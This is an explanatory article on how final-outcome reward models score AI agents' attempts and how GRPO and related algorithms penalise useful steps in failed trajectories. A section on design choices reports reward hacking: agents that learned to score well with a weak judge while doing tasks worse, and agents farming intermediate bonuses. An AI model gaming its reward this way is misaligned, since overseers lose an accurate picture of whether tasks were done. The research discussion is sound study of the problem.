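# Final-outcome reward models and partly successful AI agents: how useful steps are penalised in reinforcement learning

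## What a final-outcome reward model is and how it scores an unfinished task

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Since 2024 researchers have used this method to train AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by acting on a website, a phone or some other tool and reading what comes back. Many of these projects take the score from a final-outcome reward model, known in papers as an outcome reward model (ORM). It takes in a whole attempt and returns one number, normally 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not, even if the agent completed most of the task.

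Suppose the task is to open the WikiHow app, a library of how-to guides, find the article on repotting an orchid, and bookmark it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained phone agents on tasks of this kind in *PROGRM* (2025). Three attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | What the agent does | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Opens the search box, types "repot an orchid", opens the article, taps the bookmark icon | 1 |
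| Found but not bookmarked | Opens the search box, types "repot an orchid", opens the article, stops | 0 |
| Aimless | Scrolls up and down the home page until it runs out of steps | 0 |

The agent that found the article took the same three correct actions as the agent that finished, but fell one tap short. The aimless agent did nothing useful. Both get 0, so a training procedure that uses only the scores cannot distinguish them. On longer tasks, agents with the same score can differ even more in how far they got. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark that splits long computer tasks into subgoals, was built around the observation that an agent gets 0 whether it fails at the first subgoal or the ninth.

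### Trajectory, policy and reward

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, write it as an alternating list of screens and actions,

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, a_T, s_{T+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the screen before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there (a tap, a swipe, some typed text), and $s_{T+1}$ is the screen at the end. In the same notation a final-outcome reward model is a function of the user's instruction $I$ and the trajectory:

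$$\hat{r} = M(I, \tau) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The hat on the $r$ marks the number as an estimate of whether the task succeeded, and the estimate can be wrong. The attempt that found the orchid article is a partly successful trajectory, meaning that it completed some necessary parts of the task but not the whole task. This function can only score it as 0 or 1.

An agent's policy assigns a probability to every action it could take next in a given situation. In a language-model agent, the model's weights determine those probabilities. Each step receives a reward, and training changes the weights to raise the sum of rewards over the trajectory. Under final-outcome scoring, every step before the last has a reward of zero, so the sum equals the final verdict. When verdicts are 0 or 1, their average over many attempts is the success rate. An agent that maximises this reward therefore maximises how often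 its attempts are judged successful.

Whether a score of zero penalises an action depends on the score that was expected. Training algorithms use the advantage, which is how much better or worse an attempt or action did than expected, and they make an action less likely when its advantage is negative. A failed attempt is far below expectation if the agent usually completes the task, but only slightly below if the agent has never completed it.

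The model also has to give a single score to a long series of actions. The best solutions in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, average about ten steps, according to *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a general range of 10 to more than 100 turns, routinely totalling 100,000 tokens of text or more.

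### Where the final score comes from

The oldest source is a rule, a short program that inspects the device or website after the agent stops. For the orchid task, it would check the app's bookmarks for the article. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent entirely on binary success rewards of this sort. Rules are precise, but Xiong and colleagues consider that they take a lot of work to design and are hard to extend to open-ended tasks. They also need access to the underlying state, which a researcher has on a self-hosted copy of a shop but usually not on the real one.

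When no rule is available, researchers can prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for agents trained on live websites. Its default judge, GPT-4.1, received the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. An attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed the judge and followed the required output format. Repeated formatting errors earned a negative reward. All other attempts earned zero, including those that nearly succeeded.

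The remaining option is to train a smaller model to judge, using trajectories that already have verdicts. Yang and colleagues also tried this, training an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts with GPT-4.1's verdicts. Agents trained with the small judge averaged 68.3% success on three web benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for agents trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A trained model can also be much faster. The reward models trained in *PROGRM* returned a score in 0.05 seconds, while a prompted Claude model took more than five seconds.

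All of these are in use. Yang and colleagues list thirteen training pipelines for web agents, ten of which use a reward or judge: four use rules, three a prompted judge, one a trained judge, and two a mixture. A couple of the ten score single steps instead of whole attempts. The choice mostly depends on the environment, as pipelines on simulated or self-hosted sites tend to use rules and those on the open web use judges. A rule is not strictly a model, but it returns the same kind of number, and it also gives the unfinished orchid task a zero.

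### How DigiRL, DistRL and WebRL obtained their scores

Three systems from 2024 set the pattern that later work reacted to. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, June 2024) trained an agent to operate Android phones, using rewards from a prompted judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge had a few human-labelled examples but no access to the phone's internal state and no task-specific rules. Each attempt earned a reward of either 1 or 0 at the end.

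Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed in October with *DistRL*, a system that collected attempts from many phones and emulators in parallel. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, giving it the task and the current screenshot at each step. The reward was 1 if the screenshot showed a completed task and 0 otherwise, so the judge ran at every step but checked only whether the whole task was finished. They added penalties for repeated and invalid actions because they often found pointless repetition even in successful attempts.

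Their instructions to the judge include a worked example of a partly successful attempt. The task is to send a message to Evelyn. The screenshot shows the messaging app open at its contact list, with no message sent, and the correct answer is given as "failure". The judge learns from this example to give no credit for finding the right app, although that is a real part of the task. In one of the paper's case studies, a competing agent opens Contacts instead of the messaging app and never recovers.

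WebRL used a trained reward model in November. Qi and colleagues wanted their agent to practise on new tasks that the system generated from its own failures, but those tasks had no checking programs. So they took the WebArena tasks that did have checking programs, created variants by rewording the instructions and swapping place and product names, collected attempts, and trained a language model on the attempts and their pass or fail results. The model receives the instruction, the list of past actions and the HTML of only the last page, because web pages are long and the model's input is limited. It answers YES or NO, and the reward is 1 if YES has the higher probability and 0 otherwise. The model was right about 80% of the time.

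### Why designers chose final scores

The most obvious reason to score only the final outcome is cost, because it takes just one judge call per attempt. Yang and colleagues paid about 545 dollars for the 43,200 judge calls in a typical training run, or a little over a cent each. Their agents took roughly nine to fourteen steps on a typical task, so one call per step would have cost roughly ten times as much.

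The other ways of scoring steps are no easier. A rule for single steps usually rewards an action only if it matches what an expert did, including the button and the typed text. *PRO-CUA* (2026) points out that this requires an expert demonstration and gives the agent nothing to learn from in the bad situations its own mistakes create. Human labelling takes even more work. *OSWorld-Pro* needed more than 67,000 step-level annotations for a little over 300 tasks. Mathematics researchers often estimate a step's worth by rerunning the rest of the solution many times from that point, but this is hard to do on a phone emulator, which is slow and often cannot return to an earlier state.

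Final scores also match what the user wants. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define the outcome as whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A user who asked for a bookmark and didn't get one would not consider it done, even if the search went well.

Another problem is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, gives an agent many more opportunities to do this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as harder to collect, and easier to hack if the designer specifies them badly. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment that gave video-editing agents a fixed bonus for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage and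 reflecting on it. After the thirtieth training update, the agents kept earning more of this bonus while their final results got worse, probably because they spent their limited turns on inspecting and reflecting.

The argument that outcome rewards are hard to hack depends on a sound verdict, however, and *VeriGate* (2026) limits the claim to cases "when the verifier is trustworthy". A program that checks a bookmark list probably meets this condition, but a prompted model may not. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an off-the-shelf judge of 8 billion parameters, the training reward rose while the agent's measured success fell, so the agent had learned to score well with the judge instead of doing the tasks. A check on the end state alone will also pass a capable agent that reaches the right state by an unwanted method.

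Agents can still learn from final scores. WebRL used them to raise the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 4.8% to 42.4% on its test tasks. The objection to final scores is only that they waste or damage something along the way.

### The complaint about useful steps

The best-known wording of the objection is in the abstract of *PROGRM* (May 2025), which states that outcome reward models "can over-penalize the valuable steps in finally failed trajectories". Here, over-penalising a useful step means making it less probable because its trajectory failed. In the orchid example, the agent that found the article would become less likely to type a sensible search the next time.

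Six months earlier, Qi and colleagues had already warned that success-or-failure feedback "can penalize correct intermediate actions due to later mistakes". It can also penalise correct actions for an earlier mistake. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions that follow all receive the same penalty as that call.

The complaint conflates the verdict with how training uses it. A score of 0 for the missing bookmark is correct, and a verdict of failure can be correct even when the agent did nothing wrong. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. They would give it full marks for execution and still record a failed outcome, since the user has no product. A stricter or cleverer judge would reach the same verdicts.

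Better judging does help with mistaken verdicts. A false failure is a verdict of failure on an attempt that succeeded. It can happen when a model that writes its own marking scheme invents requirements the user never stated, which Rosset and colleagues saw frequently. A false success is the reverse. Xiong and colleagues show an agent that was asked to change the line length in a code editor but set a different option to the requested number, and the older judges they compared marked this as a success.

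The training algorithm penalises useful steps by applying the verdict to the whole attempt. Yang and colleagues assign the same advantage to every turn of an attempt, as is usual with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that compares several attempts at the same task with their average). A correct verdict of failure therefore penalises the search as much as the missing tap. A false verdict of failure does more damage, because every step it penalises belonged to a successful attempt. A false verdict of success rewards the wrong step along with the right ones.

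Not every algorithm spreads the verdict evenly, and for this reason the complaint is partly unfair to one of its targets. *PROGRM* names DistRL and WebRL as methods that penalise all the steps of a failed attempt. But Qi and colleagues also trained a second network to estimate, from the current page, the chance $V$ that the agent will eventually succeed. With their settings, the advantage of any step before the last in a failed attempt works out as

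$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage is positive whenever the step more than doubles the estimated chance of success. If opening the right article raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the step gets an advantage of +0.1 even though the attempt failed. If it raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage is −0.1. WebRL therefore protects some useful steps and penalises others, depending on how good the second network's estimates are. DigiRL's treatment is milder still, because it drops steps with a low advantage from the training data instead of lowering their probability.

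A separate problem arises when every attempt in a group fails. If the agent had made only the two unsuccessful attempts at the orchid task, both scores would equal the group's average, so neither attempt would be favoured. Yang and colleagues discard such groups. The probability of the sensible search then stays the same, and the agent learns nothing from having found the article.

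## How one final score changes the probability of every action

Most methods for training language-model agents turn the final score into a weight change by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected score fastest. For an agent with weights $\theta$ and expected score $J$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

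The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of that change. Zhang defines it as $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the expected final score from a situation and $Q$ is the expected final score after taking a particular action there. Both values are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate the advantage from attempts.

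The crudest estimate is the final score itself. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses this version with scores of 1 and 0. A failed attempt scores 0, which multiplies every term in the update by zero, so the weights do not change. Failures are penalised only if the algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score, which makes a failure's score negative. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update, because action probabilities must sum to 1, so a constant subtracted from every score cancels out. Designers subtract it because it usually makes the updates less noisy.

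### From a group of attempts to one update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task:

1. The current agent attempts the task $G$ times.
2. The reward model scores the attempts, giving $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

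4. Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$.

The mean in the third step estimates the expected score from a finite sample, as *CoRPO* (2025) points out, and removes the need to train a second network to predict it. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure for agents that operate computers and phones. The agents' attempts averaged about 15 steps, and every step in an attempt would share one advantage.

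The weights then move to increase an objective that He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, write out for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_G}{G}\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big).$$

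Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is kept between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term discourages the agent from drifting far from a reference model. At the start of an update, the ratio is 1, and the gradient of the objective without this term is the policy gradient with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage, apart from the factor $1/L_i$.

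With scores of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of attempts that succeeded. If that share is $q$, a success gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. In groups of eight:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

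A failed attempt is penalised most heavily on a task the agent has nearly mastered. If seven of eight attempts succeed and the other fails because of one missed tap, every step of the failed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. The seven successes counteract this penalty on any step they share with the failed attempt.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts a task by searching half the time and by scrolling the other half. Searching leads to success 10% of the time and scrolling never does, so the overall success rate is 5%. Training uses groups of eight attempts.

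About 66% of groups contain no success ($0.95^8$) and so give no signal. Another 28% contain exactly one success, and the remaining 6% contain more.

Take a group with one success. The successful attempt must have started with a search, which gets +2.65. Each of the seven failures gets −0.38. On average about 3.3 of those seven also started with a search, so the update treats the right first action as a mistake three times or so. That is the over-penalisation the critics describe. But the total push on searching is

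$$2.65 - 3.3 \times 0.38 \approx +1.39,$$

and the total push on scrolling is −1.39. Searching becomes more likely even though most of the attempts that used it were penalised.

In this example, the total for searching is never negative. If $K$ of the seven failures began with a search, the total is $(7-K)/\sqrt{7}$, which is zero only when all eight attempts began with a search. Otherwise the total is positive, because searching gains whenever its success rate is above the group's average, and scrolling's success rate is always zero.

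### Why the wrong pushes mostly average out

The same reasoning holds for longer attempts with many actions. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on a task, and let $g$ stand for the sum of the terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over one attempt. Averaged over all attempts, $g$ is zero, for the same reason that the baseline cancels. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{success}] = \frac{\nabla_\theta J}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{failure}] = -\frac{\nabla_\theta J}{1-p}.$$

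The log-probability gradient, averaged over failures, points directly opposite to the policy gradient, so making failures less likely moves the weights in the right direction. Failures contain good steps, but less often than successes do. In the worked example, 3.7 of the seven failures began by scrolling and 3.3 by searching, so penalising all seven counts slightly more against scrolling than against searching.

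For a single task with scores of 0 and 1, the expected GRPO update therefore points along the true policy gradient whatever the group size, provided that the attempts are independent and come from the current agent, and that length normalisation and clipping do not affect the update. *SocialRL* (2026) covers the more general case of rewards at several turns, where GRPO approaches the right direction as the group size $G$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

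The penalty on a useful step in one failed attempt is therefore mostly noise. It changes the weights, but other attempts tend to reverse the change. Chen, Liu and colleagues are right that uniform credit gives single steps inaccurate signals, but this does not mean that training makes useful steps less likely overall. In several situations, however, training does make a useful step less likely, or the step's usefulness does not raise its probability.

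### Groups in which every attempt fails

The chance that a group contains no success is $(1-p)^G$:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

At a 1% success rate, an agent needs on average about 13 groups of eight attempts, or just over 100 attempts, to obtain one group it can learn from. Adding more groups in which every attempt fails does not help, because each contributes zero to the update.

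Extra terms in the score can break the tie in an unhelpful way. He et al. subtract a small penalty for every token the agent writes, to encourage efficient actions. If a designer applies such a penalty before normalising the score, an all-fail group no longer has equal scores. The shortest failure gets the highest advantage, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a tiny difference in length into a full-sized update. An agent that gave up at once would get a higher advantage than one that found the orchid article.

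Long tasks make all-fail groups more common because more things have to go right. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyses synthetic tasks made of $n$ sub-problems, with a reward only for solving all of them. The signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is of order $p^{n/2}$, where $p$ is the chance of solving one sub-problem. With $p = 0.8$, this factor is 0.33 for ten sub-problems and 0.01 for forty. In experiments on these tasks, the benefit of giving credit for intermediate points grew exponentially with the number of sub-problems.

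*h1* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified model in which a task requires a chain of skills. Training directly on the longest tasks gives a vanishingly small learning signal. Gradually lengthening the tasks requires only polynomially many samples, about as many as training with a reward at every step. The proof assumes that practice on short tasks cannot improve the skills needed only for longer ones, and that the gradient for each skill does not shrink too fast as the agent masters it. Under these assumptions, final-outcome rewards work if the designer can supply easier versions of the task.

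### Too few samples for the noise to cancel

Averages are reliable only over many groups. Suppose searching succeeds 20% of the time and scrolling 10%, and the agent chooses each half the time. If a group has exactly one success, there is a one-in-three chance that it came from scrolling. When it did, the update almost always makes searching less likely, even though searching succeeds twice as often. Over hundreds of groups, the more frequent updates in favour of searching outweigh these, but a given task may come up only a few times in a training run.

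Agents are especially prone to this because their attempts are slow to collect. Chen, Liu and colleagues timed a batch of 256 attempts and found that most of the time was spent waiting for the environment. Collecting whole attempts took about 8.5 times as long as generating the same number of single steps in parallel.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages of rare results. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that in a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1 for the same reward. The paper separates successes that come from sound reasoning from those that do not, such as lucky ones, and the division magnifies both.

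The baseline is also biased. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate over all groups, but not over the mixed groups that change the weights. On a hard task, a group enters training only if it contains a success, so its mean is too high. In the worked example, the true success rate is 0.05, while the smallest possible mean in a mixed group of eight is 0.125. Before division by the standard deviation, each failure in such a group therefore gets at least two and a half times the penalty that the true success rate would give it, and each success gets too little credit.

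The proof assumes independent attempts and scores of 0 or 1, with an extension to other bounded scores. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. The bias distorts the size of individual updates and the weight of hard tasks relative to easy ones. It does not reverse the expected update for a task, because the groups in which every attempt fails, which would have balanced the average, contribute no update.

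### A route that works less often for now

Collecting more samples does not prevent a useful action from being penalised if, with the agent's current skills, it leads to failure more often than the alternative. Suppose an agent can complete a booking through a long form, which works 20% of the time, or through an advanced filter, which works 5% of the time but would be far more reliable with practice. If the agent uses each half the time, its average success rate is 12.5%. The filter then has an expected advantage of 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075, and the form has +0.075. Larger groups of samples give more precise estimates of these advantages but do not change their signs.

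The policy gradient is working correctly here. It raises the current agent's success rate, and $Q$ measures what happens after an action if the agent continues with its current policy. But the decline in filter use is self-reinforcing. Once the agent uses the filter only 10% of the time, the filter's expected advantage has fallen to −0.135, and a group of eight attempts contains, on average, fewer than one from which the agent can learn to use the filter better.

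However, each success through the filter also reinforces the later steps of that route, which raises its 5% success rate. The agent keeps using the route if it improves at it faster than it abandons it, which is more likely when the two routes' success rates start close together. A method that credited the agent for getting further along the filter route could keep the agent using it, if the method recognised the progress correctly.

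### Steps that every attempt shares

Suppose all eight attempts begin by opening the search box and only one succeeds. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so that step receives a total of 2.65 − 7 × 0.38 ≈ 0. Because no attempt began differently, the group provides no evidence about whether opening the search box helps. The same happens to a useful middle step that every attempt reaches, although comparing the attempts from that point on can recover some information about what followed.

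Length normalisation upsets this balance. The objective that He and colleagues give divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a short attempt counts for more. Let the successful attempt have 1,000 tokens. If the seven failures gave up after 500 tokens each, the shared first step receives

$$\frac{2.65}{1000} - \frac{7 \times 0.38}{500} \approx -0.0026$$

from each of its tokens. If the failures wandered on for 2,000 tokens each, the result is about +0.0013. The agent opened the same search box in both cases, and the length of what came later decided whether that became more or less likely. Unlike the noise in the worked example, this push has the same sign in every group where failures are shorter. It is negligible for a step that the agent was almost certain to take anyway, because the gradient of the log-probability is then close to zero.

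Many libraries now divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026), which calls this credit assignment fairer for long answers. Every token then has the same weight, and the net update to the shared step returns to zero. However, a long failure carries more total weight than a short one because it has more tokens to penalise.

Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, once a penalised token has lost 20% of its probability or a favoured token has gained 20%, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction. The variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) sets the two limits separately, so a designer can allow larger increases for tokens in rare successful attempts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* notes that clipping bounds the ratio of probabilities but does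 not change the advantage. At the first gradient step on a batch, the ratio is 1, so the full advantage of −2.65 or −0.38 applies. The next batch starts from the lowered probability, so a step penalised in every batch can keep becoming less likely.

These calculations also treat each action's probability as if it could change independently. But a network uses the same weights for all actions, so lowering the probability of a failed response can also lower the probability of similar correct ones, an effect called likelihood displacement.

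### What a learned value function changes

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method from which GRPO derives, trains a second network to estimate $V(s)$, as WebRL does, so the advantage can differ between steps of the same attempt. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that PPO generally computes it with generalised advantage estimation. With no discount for delay, the formula is

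$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the final score in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ at the last step. Each $\delta$ is the change in the estimated chance of success at one step, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count.

In the first worked example, the estimated chance of success is 0.05 at the start and 0.10 after a search. Suppose it stays at 0.10 until the agent misses the last of 15 steps, when it drops to 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the search gets 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, a penalty for the later mistake. With $\lambda = 0$, it gets +0.05, and only the last step is penalised. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the later drop counts about half as much against the search, and the result is almost exactly zero. WebRL's formula, which rewards a step that more than doubles the estimated chance of success, lies between the extremes.

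However, the network has to learn its estimates from the same sparse outcomes, and Zhang reports that researchers still debate how good these estimates are for language models. If every attempt so far has failed, the network may learn to predict zero everywhere, and then no step gets more credit than another. If the network is too optimistic, it can penalise every step in a group where all attempts fail. For example, with an estimate of 0.3 throughout and $\lambda = 1$, each step gets an advantage of −0.3, whereas GRPO would leave the weights unchanged.

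### Whether final outcomes are inherently harder to learn from

Many of these difficulties are specific to particular algorithms. Separate theoretical work compares how many attempts any algorithm would need if it received only final outcomes with how many it would need if it received a reward after each step.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the most optimistic result on learning from final outcomes. Its method starts with a fixed dataset of past attempts, each with one total reward, and searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The extra error grows only polynomially with the number of steps $H$, so learning from outcome feedback is no harder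 than learning from step feedback, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

This is surprising because an overestimate at one step could cancel out an underestimate at another. The proof relies on situations that recur across attempts. If many attempts pass through the same page, different beginnings combine with different endings, so errors before and after the page cannot cancel every time. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms.

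The result holds only if the total is a sum of step rewards, the candidate set contains the true reward function, the data include each relevant action in each relevant situation often enough, and future rewards and transitions depend only on the current situation. The last condition is a problem for language-model agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues, for example, define the agent's situation to include all earlier screenshots and responses, so two different attempts hardly ever reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model adds each token to its context, covering every situation means covering every whole attempt, which can take exponentially more data.

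"Step reward" also has a narrower meaning here than in debates about agents. If the true reward is 1 for a finished booking and 0 before that, seeing the reward at each step adds no information until the end. The theorem does not compare outcome scores with feedback from a judge who says that the agent has found the right page. For that kind of feedback, Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward, a form of reward shaping, without changing which policy is best. They also show that using $Q$ instead can produce a policy that scores below the best one by at least a third of the maximum score.

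Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed dataset of attempts with $H$ steps each, where the step rewards add up to the total. With a single label per attempt, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes roughly $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step rewards. The extra factor of $H$ remains even in a deterministic environment with two actions per step and good data coverage. Their algorithm that achieves the $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rate assumes that its candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values.

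A learner may need far more attempts when an attempt scores 1 only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, or about 33,000 for 15 steps, again with deterministic transitions and good coverage of single steps. As with a combination lock, nearly every attempt scores zero. An agent's task is closer to this case than to a sum of rewards, although in real tasks an agent can usually make some mistakes and still succeed, and can take more than one route.

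*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own attempts. Its algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, about $H$ times as many as a comparable method with step rewards. The result holds when the candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values, when they remain adequate as the algorithm updates its estimates, and when one fixed mix of data could cover what every candidate policy does. The algorithm must fit rewards and values jointly, because fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can trap the agent in places where it gathers no useful data.

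Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct two-step tasks, with known transitions, where outcome feedback needs exponentially more attempts than step feedback. The exponent is the number of features in the reward function, so even short tasks can be hard to learn from outcome feedback.

Dividing an attempt into scored segments can reduce the reward lost during learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) assumes known transitions and rewards that are linear in known features. Each segment receives a yes-or-no verdict, and a yes becomes more likely as the segment's total reward rises. The upper bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $m$ is the number of segments. If $H r_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about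 22,000 for one final verdict and 12 for four segments. A lower bound shows that the exponential dependence is unavoidable in this setting. When a segment's total reward is high, the verdict is nearly always yes, so a slightly better action hardly changes the probability of a yes.

These results all leave out pretraining, which makes outcome rewards workable in practice. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu include it in a simplified language model where only the last layer learns, each prompt has a single correct response, and a clear margin separates the correct next token from the others. If the pretrained model already gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, policy gradient with outcome rewards needs a number of reward checks roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, $1/\alpha$ is 20, which is then multiplied by factors for the margin and the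 target error.

If the pretrained model does no better than guessing, the number of reward queries needed to find a correct response can grow as $k^N$ for a response of $N$ tokens with $k$ choices each. A checker that confirms after each token whether the response is still correct reduces this to about $Nk$. With two choices and 20 tokens, that means about 40 queries instead of a million. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu contrast this with the result of Jia and colleagues. Past attempts may be enough to learn a good reward model, but a learner may still have to query that model exponentially many times before it finds a response that scores.

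## How often useful steps are penalised, and the link to training collapse

A useful step in a failed attempt may not become less likely during training, because other attempts can reverse the penalty. Researchers have studied search agents to measure how many penalised steps were useful and how the probability of those steps changed during training. Search agents answer factual questions by querying a search engine, reading the returned documents and searching again if needed. They suit this work because each search returns a list of documents that researchers can compare between attempts.

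### How many penalised steps were useful

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train search agents on questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent made five attempts at each question, with up to four searches per attempt and three documents per search. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, 43.97% of the intermediate steps that received a negative advantage were probably correct. The share was higher for searches early in an attempt, which leave more room for a later mistake.

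Nobody can directly observe whether a search was correct, so the researchers used a proxy. For each question, they took the attempts with the best answer, provided it was good enough, and pooled the documents those attempts had retrieved. They counted a penalised step as probably correct if all of its documents were in the pool. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. If a failed attempt retrieved the same three articles about the film as a successful one and then misread the director's name, its first search would count as probably correct.

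To check the proxy, they gave each step a score equal to the share of its documents that were in the pool. They then asked another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge 100 steps at each score:

| Share of the step's documents in the pool | Steps the model judged helpful |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| One third | 39% |
| Two thirds | 59% |
| All | 83% |

The researchers also judged 100 of the top-scored steps themselves and found 89% helpful. The proxy is therefore informative, but some top-scored steps are unhelpful and some lower-scored steps are helpful. If the model's rates hold for penalised steps, about 37% of those steps were helpful and had a top score, and at least another 9% were helpful but scored lower. The total is at least 46%, which is close to the headline figure.

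In this experiment, Wu and colleagues used an F1 score as the reward, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and set it to zero if the output broke the required format. For a question about the winner of a 2015 rugby league final, the answer "North Queensland" scores 0.8 against the correct "North Queensland Cowboys". If the other four attempts score 1, this one is below average, and GRPO penalises every search in it. Some of the 43.97% may therefore come from attempts that nearly got the answer right. With a strict 0-or-1 reward, the share could be higher or lower.

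The proxy also needs a good attempt to compare with. For most of the training run, 25–30% of groups had none, so every step in them scored zero on the proxy, however useful. GRPO can still penalise useful searches in these groups, and the proxy doesn't count those penalties. This happens because F1 scores a wrong answer that shares a word with the right one above a wrong answer that shares none. With an all-or-nothing reward, every attempt in these groups would score zero, and GRPO would not update the weights based on them.

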